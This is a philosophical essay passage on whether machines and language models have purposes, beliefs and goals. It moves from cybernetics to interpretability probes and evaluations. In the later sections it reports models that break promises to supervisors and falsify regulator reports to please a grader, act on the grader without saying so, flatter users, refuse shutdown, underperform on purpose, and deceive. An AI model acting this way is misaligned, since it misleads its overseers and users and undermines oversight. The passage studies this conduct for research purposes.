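Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, made the first well-known attempt at such a test. They studied an object only through its inputs and outputs. They called its behaviour passive if the energy comes from whatever is acting on the object, and active if the object supplies the energy. A thermometer is passive because the warmth of the room pushes the column up. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

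"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) denies that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but is not heading for any final condition, and a person can fire a gun at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different, because the error in its course controls its steering. This is negative feedback, and a thermostat uses it too, since the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the switch.

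The comparison between people and machines was useful in medicine because it led to a hypothesis about the brain. A machine of this kind that corrects its course too strongly swings further to each side until it misses its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, do the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this feedback. Their hypothesis is about how the patient's hand reaches a goal and doesn't explain why the patient wants a drink.

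The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions were far too broad. Under them, a still object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would reach a final condition with a definite relation to another event, so breaking down would be its purpose. A roulette wheel would acquire a purpose as soon as someone added a weight to it.

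Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". But they accepted the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle as cases of passive purposeful behaviour. This was consistent, but if a needle that settles towards the north has a purpose, it is hard to see why the column of liquid in a thermometer, which settles at the height for 14 degrees, has none.

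Taylor also thought the definition left out purposes that fail. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry noticed in 1918 that someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find. The hunt is purposeful, but no pin sends back signals to guide it, and the hunter never reaches the final condition. The obvious fix is to say that the hunter *would* stop and pick up a pin if one turned up. But that makes purpose partly a matter of what someone would do in circumstances that never arise, which nobody can determine from what actually happens.

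*The Things We Do* quotes a passage in which Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car chasing a man and ask what difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical controls were steering instead of a human being. The man should run the same way in either case. But if a person is driving, the purpose is the driver's and not the car's, so someone who thinks that a machine's purposes belong to people will want to know who or what is steering.

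### Comparing two explanations

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted as directed to a goal" was vague. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced it with a calculation. An observer watches a system and considers two kinds of explanation. If the system is a "device", some rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an "agent", it has a goal and mostly chooses the best available action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

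P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>)

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow.

The language model that has to warm an office after the boiler fails takes three steps: it looks for an electric heater, writes to the caretaker, and checks the temperature again. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each step has a probability of 1/10 under the device explanations, so *M*<sub>d</sub> is 1/1000. Suppose also that the observer considers only one goal, a warm office, and that an agent with this goal would take each step with a probability of 1/2, so *M*<sub>g</sub> is 1/8. The probability that the model is an agent is then 0.125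 / 0.126, or about 99%.

Now suppose that the observer had considered a hundred equally likely goals, and that the other ninety-nine made these steps very improbable. *M*<sub>g</sub> falls to about 0.00125, and the probability that the model is an agent falls to about 56%, although the model has done the same things. More evidence would soon raise that probability again, but after three steps it depends heavily on which goals the observer thought possible beforehand.

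Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the four balloons, and a device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more probable by about 940 to 1. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Because the method has no third option, a triangle that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither explanation fitted it well.

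In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The device explanation came out much more probable if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but the agent explanation did if the observer allowed for such changes. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and call it a subjective probability.

They place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its goal and its mechanical rule are about equally simple to state, so the probability stays near one half. They do not discuss thermometers, but the goal "it wants its column to match the temperature" also seems about as simple as the thermometer's mechanical rule. To exclude the thermometer, an observer would have to allow only goals about something outside the machine, as the balloons are outside the triangle.

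Their most interesting example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of it, a network that proposes moves, plays well even though it only reacts to the current position and doesn't look ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A language model is also a huge list of numbers, so this method could count it as an agent even if it never plans anything. The method takes the idea that a pattern is real if it shortens the description and makes it measurable. It has the same weakness as that idea, because it would also count Block's look-up table as an agent.

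Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the method depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does the best possible job of stopping the water, but only by accident.

### Rewiring the heater

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that blocks a pipe, because the rock would stay the same size and let the water past if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit counts as an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

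They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it heads right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it heads left, its chance is 30%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, heading left becomes the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had enough trials to learn this will change direction. If it does, an experimenter has good evidence that it was heading right to get the cheese and not from habit.

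Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenter changes one feature of the set-up at a time, such as the ice or the position of the cheese, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and records whether its policy changes. Under suitable assumptions, the results show which parts of the system are making decisions and which outcomes the decisions are for. The experimenter need not assume beforehand that anything is an agent.

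Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. Suppose the room is at 14 degrees and the dial is set to 21. The switch closes, as it always does in a cold room, and cold air comes out. The room gets colder, so the switch stays closed. A person at the controls who knew about the change would turn the heater off. The thermostat does not adapt, so they conclude that it is not an agent, although it has the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought was enough for purpose.

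But they add that the answer changes if we count the process that created the thermostat as part of the system. If its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the switch to work the other way round, so the thermostat *together with its creation process* adapts and is an agent. This fits the sceptic's claim that a thermostat's purposes belong to people, but it also makes the test very easy to pass. A plumber who cuts a stone to fit a pipe would have cut a bigger stone for a wider pipe, so the stone and the plumber together are also an agent.

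Kenton and colleagues say much the same about systems that learn by reinforcement, in which a training program rewards some actions and so makes them more frequent. The training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally is not, because it can no longer adapt. This case gives the sceptic less support, because although people choose the rewards, a program finds the policy and would find a different one in a changed environment without anybody redesigning it.

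A language model's stored numbers are also frozen when people use it, so whether it fails for the same reason depends on what "policy" means. Suppose that someone reverses the office heating controls, and that the model can read the temperature after each command. It sends the command to heat, finds that the room has got colder, and tries the command to cool. Alternatively, someone could tell it about the fault, which is how Kenton and colleagues would inform a person. In a strict sense the model's policy has not changed, because the same frozen network was always going to respond to those readings in that way. But in that sense a person who learns about the fault may not have changed policy either, if the brain was always going to respond to the news in that way, and Kenton and colleagues do count people as agents. If "policy" instead means what someone does about a cold room once they know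 how the heater works, then both people and the model have changed theirs.

That would group the language model with the mouse, at least for this one change. Passing the test is not a great achievement, because an engineer could add a few lines of software to a thermostat so that it reversed its switch whenever the room moved away from the set temperature. The modified thermostat would cope with the rewired heater but with almost no other change, such as a broken boiler or a meeting that had moved upstairs.

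### Measuring how goal-directed a model is

It therefore seems better to ask how many changes a system can adapt to than whether it can adapt at all. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says that an AI system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program may adapt very well, but only to chess positions. Language models, by contrast, can deal with almost any subject, but they may change their behaviour because of something irrelevant, such as a detail of how a request is worded.

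It is hard to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal, because it can fail at a task from lack of ability. If a model doesn't warm the office, it may not have been pursuing that goal, or it may not have known how. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses the abilities it has. After accounting for what each model could do, the study tested it on tasks that required it to combine those abilities.

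Suppose a model acting at random would score 20 on a task, and separate tests of the model's abilities suggest it could score 80 if it used those abilities fully. If it actually scores 50, it has closed half of the gap between 20 and 80, so we might call it half goal-directed on this task. A weaker model that could score at most 50, and did, would be fully goal-directed despite getting the same score.

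The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This counts against describing those models as single-mindedly pursuing whatever goal they are given. But a score below the maximum is no evidence that a model has no goals, since a person who does less careful work than she can still has goals. The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since trained newer ones much more heavily to carry out long tasks.

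*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test with the rewired heater, because it examines what an agent does when its environment changes. After checking that the agent had the necessary abilities, the researchers altered its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks in which some goals were only means to others. The agent coped well with these intermediate goals and with changes that left a task equally difficult. It did less well as tasks got harder, and irrelevant things that looked like goals influenced its behaviour.

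The success with means and ends matters because Perry had doubted that a thermostat could have a purpose in the full sense. He thought it made no sense to say that the thermostat switches on *in order to* restore the temperature. That would require a creature that tries something, fails, and tries something else, with one lasting aim that explains the repeated attempts and determines what counts as success. The 2026 agent is much closer to this than a thermostat is. Its responses to irrelevant cues count against it, though such cues also sway people. A more serious doubt is whether its aim lasts or each new cue can replace it.

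### What a defender of the life-necessary thesis could accept

Someone who holds Long's life-necessary thesis could accept every one of these results, because they don't answer his objection that a robot's success is only success for its designers. Each test measures how well a system's behaviour fits a goal, such as a balloon, some cheese or a warm room, but not whether reaching that goal matters to the system.

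A language model that passes by finding another way to warm the office when the controls work backwards would still differ from a thermostat that somebody has set wrongly. The objector therefore couldn't use the thermostat to show that the model has no aim, and would have to rely entirely on the fact that it isn't alive.

The tests also raise a difficulty about living things. Suppose that swimming towards sugar began to lead bacteria into poison. A single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards the sugar and die, although natural selection might produce bacteria that turned away. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, the bacterium, like the thermostat, adapts only if we count the process that made it. Although the bacterium has needs of its own, its failure to adapt seems a good reason not to say that it intends to reach the sugar. Long could reply that intention requires both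 needs and this kind of adaptation. That would exclude both the bacterium and the language model, but only the requirement of needs would exclude the model.

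## Whether language models have states that work as beliefs and goals

If someone could make Block's look-up table large enough, it would pass any test that examines only behaviour. It could even contain a sensible response to a rewired heater. Realists about beliefs and goals therefore want to know what happens inside the machine. They hold that "the model believes that the boiler has failed" is true only if the model has an inner state that represents the boiler as having failed and helps to determine what the model does next.

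Realists disagree about how closely a machine's inner workings must resemble ours for it to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts two versions of realism. On David Lewis's version, a belief is whatever state fits our everyday truisms about belief, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. A program that stores its observations and plans as English sentences and acts on them could then have beliefs almost by design. On the other version, a belief is whatever state scientific psychology discovers in people, and a machine with very different internals may have no beliefs. On both versions, the answer depends on how the machine works, which researchers can investigate.

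### The board inside Othello-GPT

One of the clearest early investigations, and Goldstein and Levinstein's main example, used the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate, simpler program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was 1.7%.

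The researchers also tested whether the model used the board state that the probe had found. The model's activity might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to reconstruct the board from that list. They edited the activity so that it corresponded to a different board, for example by turning a black square white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when they were illegal in the actual game, so it was using the state that the probe had found.

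Memorization can't explain this well either. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the researchers trained the model without any of the games that start with one particular move, it did just as well on those games, even though Block's machine would have had no entries for them.

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to continue sequences can contain a state that represents something and guides its output. The claim that a language model only predicts the next word is therefore a poor argument that it represents nothing, because it may make those predictions by representing the world. But the experiment gives no evidence that Othello-GPT wants to win or has any other goal.

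Goldstein and Levinstein argue that larger models also meet the conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Some philosophers require the relations among inner states to match the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Researchers found something like this in Llama 2, a model trained only on text. A probe could use the model's internal activity for the names of cities and landmarks to lay those places out in a recognizable map of the world.

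### Why a history of training may matter

A thermometer's column carries information about the temperature, so carrying information can't be enough for having beliefs. Fred Dretske's information-based theory of representation adds a condition about learning. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state represents something only if it carried information about that thing by the end of the period in which its owner learned to use it. A thermostat has no such learning period. An engineer connected its metal strip to the switch because the engineer knew that the strip bends as the room cools.

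In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends instead on the function of the system that produces it, and natural selection usually determines that function. For example, toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because it helped their ancestors catch flies.

Both theories may favour a trained network over a hand-wired device. If tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves, training will strengthen the state that does so *because* it tracks the board. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough like natural selection. Although mutations are random and the adjustments in training are not, in both cases a state survives because of what it does. This also makes it harder to say that the state's meaning comes from people. Somebody's knowledge explains why a thermostat's strip is connected to its switch, but nobody knew that Othello-GPT had a state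 that tracked the board until researchers looked for it.

The contrast is less sharp than it first appears, since engineers also tried out thermostats and kept the designs that worked. Theories of this kind also have the awkward consequence that if an exact copy of a trained network arose by accident, it would represent nothing because it had no history, even though it would behave just as the original does.

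They also leave some doubt about what a trained state represents. A toad's state might represent flies, or only small, dark, moving things. Similarly, a state that helps a model predict the word "Madrid" might represent a city or only a pattern in text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world is an efficient way to predict text about it. Their reply is more convincing for models that developers have trained further with tools, because the reward may then depend on whether a program runs, not just on whether it looks right.

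### Looking for an inner mark of truth

A belief is more general than a record of a game board, since people have beliefs about kidneys and capital cities as well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether models have some general way of marking a claim as true or false that they then use in deciding what to print. They propose four criteria for recognizing one, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

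- **Accuracy:** the mark should mostly be right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of mark should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- **Use:** the mark should affect what the model does, as a belief would.

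They illustrate use with a model advising someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers switched the model's mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should start recommending the newspaper.

Early attempts to find such a mark failed. One team built probes that could tell true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but the sentences included no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after training the probes on some other negations. The probes had picked up a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth. Many properties correlate with truth in this way, including being widely believed and being easy to check online.

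Other researchers later found that models seem to represent truth differently even for closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. This counts against uniformity, but it may not matter much to a realist. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because a uniform representation would be easier for researchers to find and read. A model that represented truth differently for each subject could still have beliefs.

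A more recent experiment tests coherence using only models' responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked for 16 different responses to each case. For a patient, they might ask how probable the disease was, whether to order a test, or whether to accept a bet at given odds.

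Some of these requests should lead to the same decision. If missing a case is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, a doctor should test anyone whose probability of disease *p* satisfies 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. A model with a settled opinion about how likely a patient is to have the disease should therefore make the same choice whether the instructions give a threshold of 33% or how much worse one mistake is than the other.

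Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's responses to estimate a single number for each case, which they treated as the model's degree of belief. They then used that number to predict the model's other responses. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

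This is good evidence that strong models respond as if they had one opinion about each case rather than a separate reaction to each way of asking. It is weaker evidence for the realist, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from the responses rather than finding it in the network. To satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, someone would have to locate the opinion in the network and change it, as the Othello researchers did with the model's representation of the board.

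### Teaching a model what its grader wants

An intention also requires a goal, and goals are harder to find. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we can often work out what an agent believes, wants or does if we know the other two. We can be confident that an animal wants food and safety, so we can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. We are usually unsure about both a language model's beliefs and its goals.

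*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by giving a model a belief and observing what it did. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In such a run, the rewards come from an automatic grader that scores the model's outputs. A model that aims to score well with the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

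They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same version on them. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how any model had behaved, because the copies might then have imitated that behavior. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise.

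| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, whichever behavior that was. Another test, of whether the model would falsify figures in a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

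The documents had to describe two parties' preferences because, in pilot experiments, when they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model could then do what the grader wanted while believing it was serving the user.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences unrelated to honesty, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs, using 36 separately trained copies for each of four stages of training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on. The balance changed comparatively little in pairs that left out the grader. If later versions had only been better at absorbing documents, those pairs would probably have changed too.

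To check the method, the researchers trained other models, each to please one particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

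A fixed habit poorly explains these results, because the researchers had invented the preferences, and two copies of the same model behaved in opposite ways depending on which preferences they had learned about. The experiment resembles the one in which a mouse changes direction when the ice on the floor gets worse, except that here the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and kept the task the same. The late version of o3 seems to have had something that worked as a belief about the grader, and a tendency to act on it that worked as a goal.

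These results are uncertain, partly because the growth over training comes from a single run and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Like Smolin and Wilder, the researchers inferred the inner states from behaviour.

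Anthropic has come closer to finding such a state inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, its report on Claude Fable 5 describes probes showing that the model's activity differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activity away from the model's representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This repeats the Othello experiment in a far more capable model, with a representation that matters more. Interference can lower a model's reward just by damaging the model, so the change in behaviour is better evidence than the loss of reward, especially if unrelated behaviour stays the same.

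### What the written reasoning leaves out

Some versions of o3 wrote openly about their graders before answering. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and ignored the user's request.

This text is an incomplete record of what leads to a model's actions. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have acted on the grader's preferences without writing about them. Anthropic's monitoring of internal activity in another Claude model, Opus 4.8, found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

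A model may write "I want to help the user" while pursuing something else, and it may have a goal it never writes about. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that current models struggle to carry out complicated deceptive plans unless they write out their reasoning, so the text must contribute to what the models do. People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of what they do, and we conclude that they have motives they don't fully understand.

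### Gemini as Qwen and Gemini as a secret agent

Beliefs normally last for a while, but what a model seems to believe can change with a line of text. In the instructions that precede a conversation, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was Gemini. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the original instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so that it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

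In another test, the instructions cast Gemini as a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House after a security breach. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Gemini assured him that it was, and described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When the researchers gave Gemini roles from this collection of tests and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. Treating the agent's reassurance as a lie by Gemini would be the same mistake as accusing a novelist of lying because a character did.

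These results make it harder to establish what a model believes, but they don't show that it believes nothing. A model has few ways to find out which model it is, and its instructions are usually reliable, so changing its answer when its instructions change may be a reasonable response to evidence. Gemini also dropped the role of the secret agent as soon as someone asked it to, but kept saying it was Qwen, which suggests a real distinction between pretending and believing.

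A model that gives up a well-established fact for a bad reason is more worrying. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five such facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about knowledge, or used the models' earlier concessions against them, but offered no evidence. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that they were friends and that friends trust each other. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer and resisted arguments that had worked on the older ones, but other arguments could still get newer models to give up the facts.

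When an appeal to friendship changes a model's answer about a capital city, the model may not have changed its belief. People also say things they don't believe to keep a friend happy, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's inconsistent answers might sometimes reflect a steady aim of pleasing the user. Giving the model a task could test this. If it agrees that Barcelona is Spain's capital but books a flight to Madrid when asked to arrange a trip to the Spanish parliament, that would suggest it agreed only to please the user. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the facts they tested did not work as core beliefs under this kind of pressure, not that the models had no beliefs.

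### Whose beliefs would they be?

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. If that is right, "Gemini believes the documents are safe" could be wrong even though something in the network represents the documents as safe, because the belief would belong to the secret agent Gemini is playing. The network might be able to play thousands of characters with different opinions without having any opinions of its own.

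This view is compatible with the evidence from inside models. A network that plays a secret agent still has to keep track of what the agent knows, and changing the state that tracks this should change the agent's next line. Experiments like the Othello ones can therefore show that a state exists and that it guides behaviour, without showing whose state it is. They have shown both for some fairly specific states, such as a model's representation of the board, and the work on graders gives good evidence of both in much larger models. Nobody has yet shown that such states belong to a single subject that persists from one conversation to the next.

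Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent. A model that writes poetry with someone on Monday and plays chess with her on Tuesday would then be two agents, and the chess-playing agent would have no interest in poetry. Smolin and Wilder tested a related idea. They let a model reason about a case for a while, generated several continuations from the same point, and compared the beliefs they inferred for each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it can be useful to distinguish what one running copy believes from what the underlying model believes.

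The late version of o3 is the best candidate for something more lasting. Its tendency to side with the grader grew over weeks or months of training the same network and appeared in many different tasks, so it can't have come from a character created by one user's prompt. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may think about graders when writing code and not when chatting, and they make no claim about the model as a whole. Different characters could also share a tendency across many conversations without being a single agent.

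How much this matters depends on the intention in question. A model that has to warm an office by nine needs an aim that lasts until nine, which a single long task can provide. A model that behaves well in tests so that it can do something else after its release would need an aim that lasts across conversations, either in its weights or in notes it leaves for itself. Evidence that a model had an aim during one task would not be evidence that it had an aim lasting across conversations.

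## What misalignment, deception and volition each require

The terms "misaligned", "deceptive" and "acting of its own will" have different requirements, and a machine can meet some of them without meeting the rest. People who argue about machine minds often treat the three as one accusation. But a model would need a lasting aim to plot against its developers, while it can be misaligned, in one common sense of the word, without having any aims.

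### Misaligned wheels and misaligned models

A mechanic who says a car's wheels are misaligned means they don't point the way the manufacturer specified. The car pulls to one side and wears out its tyres. This description isn't anthropomorphic, because wheels don't have to want anything to be misaligned.

Some uses of "misalignment" in AI are close to the mechanic's. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which Costa quotes, describes the problem as "unintended and harmful behavior" in machine learning systems. *Gone Rogue?*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, calls models misaligned after tests in which they refused to shut down, but it denies that they have any intent and blames the refusals on flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions. On this usage, a model can be misaligned because people trained it badly, whereas the sceptic with the thermostat argues that a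 machine is not misaligned if the fault lies with people.

If unintended behaviour is enough to make a machine misaligned, then a thermometer is misaligned when its maker has printed the scale four degrees too high, although the usual word is "miscalibrated". So is a thermostat that someone has wired to cool the room when it should heat it. ELIZA would be misaligned if Weizenbaum had mistyped a template and the program printed gibberish, and ChatGPT was misaligned when it made up lines from Guinzburg's essays.

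Other definitions mention goals. Naik and colleagues (2025), whom Costa also quotes, define misalignment as a conflict between "the internal goals pursued by the model" and the goals its deployer intended. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) similarly defines it as a discrepancy between a system's objectives and those its developers intended. Neither a thermometer nor ELIZA can be misaligned in this sense, because neither pursues a goal. McCarthy did credit the thermostat with a goal, that the room should be OK. But even if he was right, the miswired thermostat has the goal its owner wants it to have and merely fails to reach it. A thermostat set to 12 degrees by mistake would be a better candidate for misalignment.

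Costa objects that the definition by Naik and colleagues assumes that models have internal goals. This is a fair complaint if researchers infer the goals only from the unwanted behaviour the goals are supposed to explain. Costa also finds it inconsistent that the paper uses the term "intent misalignment" but describes the model's goals as unintended. But the goals are unintended by the *developers*. A son may intend to skip school even though his parents don't intend him to. Costa has a better example in a 2025 report by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Its abstract describes models as "intentionally underperforming in tests", but the main text explains that the definition does not rely on intent, which can be hard to establish. Someone who read only the abstract would think the report makes a stronger claim than it does.

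Researchers have reason to mention goals, because a purely behavioural definition counts every failure as misalignment. Suppose one model adds up a column of figures wrongly and another falsifies the total because its grader favours round numbers. Both do something unintended. More training in arithmetic should help the first, but it might only make the second better at falsifying totals. *The Shadow Self* (2026) therefore separates misalignment, which comes from an agent's own reasoning and values, from malfunction and from misuse by people. Under this distinction, the miswired thermostat is a malfunction.

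Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, take a position in between. They call a system misaligned when it "knowingly" causes harm that its developers did not intend, but they define knowing so broadly that the system doesn't need a guilty mind. The harm must have an "intrinsic reason", which is a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. For example, a model that praises an argument whenever the user has said that he likes it is misaligned, even if it can't explain what it is doing. Something in the model registers the user's opinion and changes the verdict, and researchers could train a probe to find it. If the model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so, it has only made a mistake.

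The miswired thermostat also makes only a mistake in this sense, because nothing in it registers how the heater is wired. But Shah and colleagues count a loan-assessment program as misaligned if some part of it marks down applicants from a minority, and such a program can be far simpler than a chatbot. One can establish misalignment of this kind without finding an intention, so "knowingly" is a misleading word for what the definition requires.

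Costa worries that talk of misalignment shifts blame from people to machines, and compares it to saying that the atomic bomb, "in a crisis of misalignment, detonated of its own accord". The words "of its own accord" make that statement absurd. If a bomb went off early because of a badly fitted fuse, it would have done something nobody intended, and investigators would still look for whoever fitted the fuse. Calling a machine "misaligned" in the mechanic's sense therefore does not excuse the people responsible for it.

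But the comparison with wheels also limits what a researcher can conclude, because wheels don't hide their misalignment or resist being straightened. A researcher who answers the charge of anthropomorphism by pointing to wheels, and then warns that a misaligned model may conceal its aims, has switched to a definition of misalignment that requires goals, and needs evidence that the model has some.

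### Deception with and without intention

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the usual philosophical definition of deception requires the deceiver to cause a false belief in someone else, and to do so with an intention or goal. By this definition, a footballer who feints left and runs right deceives the defender without saying anything. A stranger who gives wrong directions by mistake does not deceive, because he was not trying to mislead anyone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, adds that the deceiver must privately hold an accurate view of the facts.

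*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* uses an example to show why a misleading statement is not enough for deception. A machine tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it, as a dishonest trader would. But the second toss is independent of the first, and the false report is not selected for its effect on what the user believes.

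An experimenter can test whether a language model is any different by comparing two kinds of false report: denying an illegal trade it made, which protects the profit, and confessing to one it never made, which gains nothing. A model that favours falsehood only when it brings a benefit is probably responding to the advantage of misleading someone. In experiments on two families of models, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism it seemed to reveal. Other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

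Biologists also speak of deception where nobody suspects an intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* borrows a scale from research on animals. At the bottom is the stick insect, which can't stop its body from fooling predators. Higher up are an opossum that plays dead when threatened and a dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. At the top is a poker player who bets high to make her opponent think she has a good hand. The dog's owner could test whether it is more like the opossum or the poker player by looking plainly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a habit.

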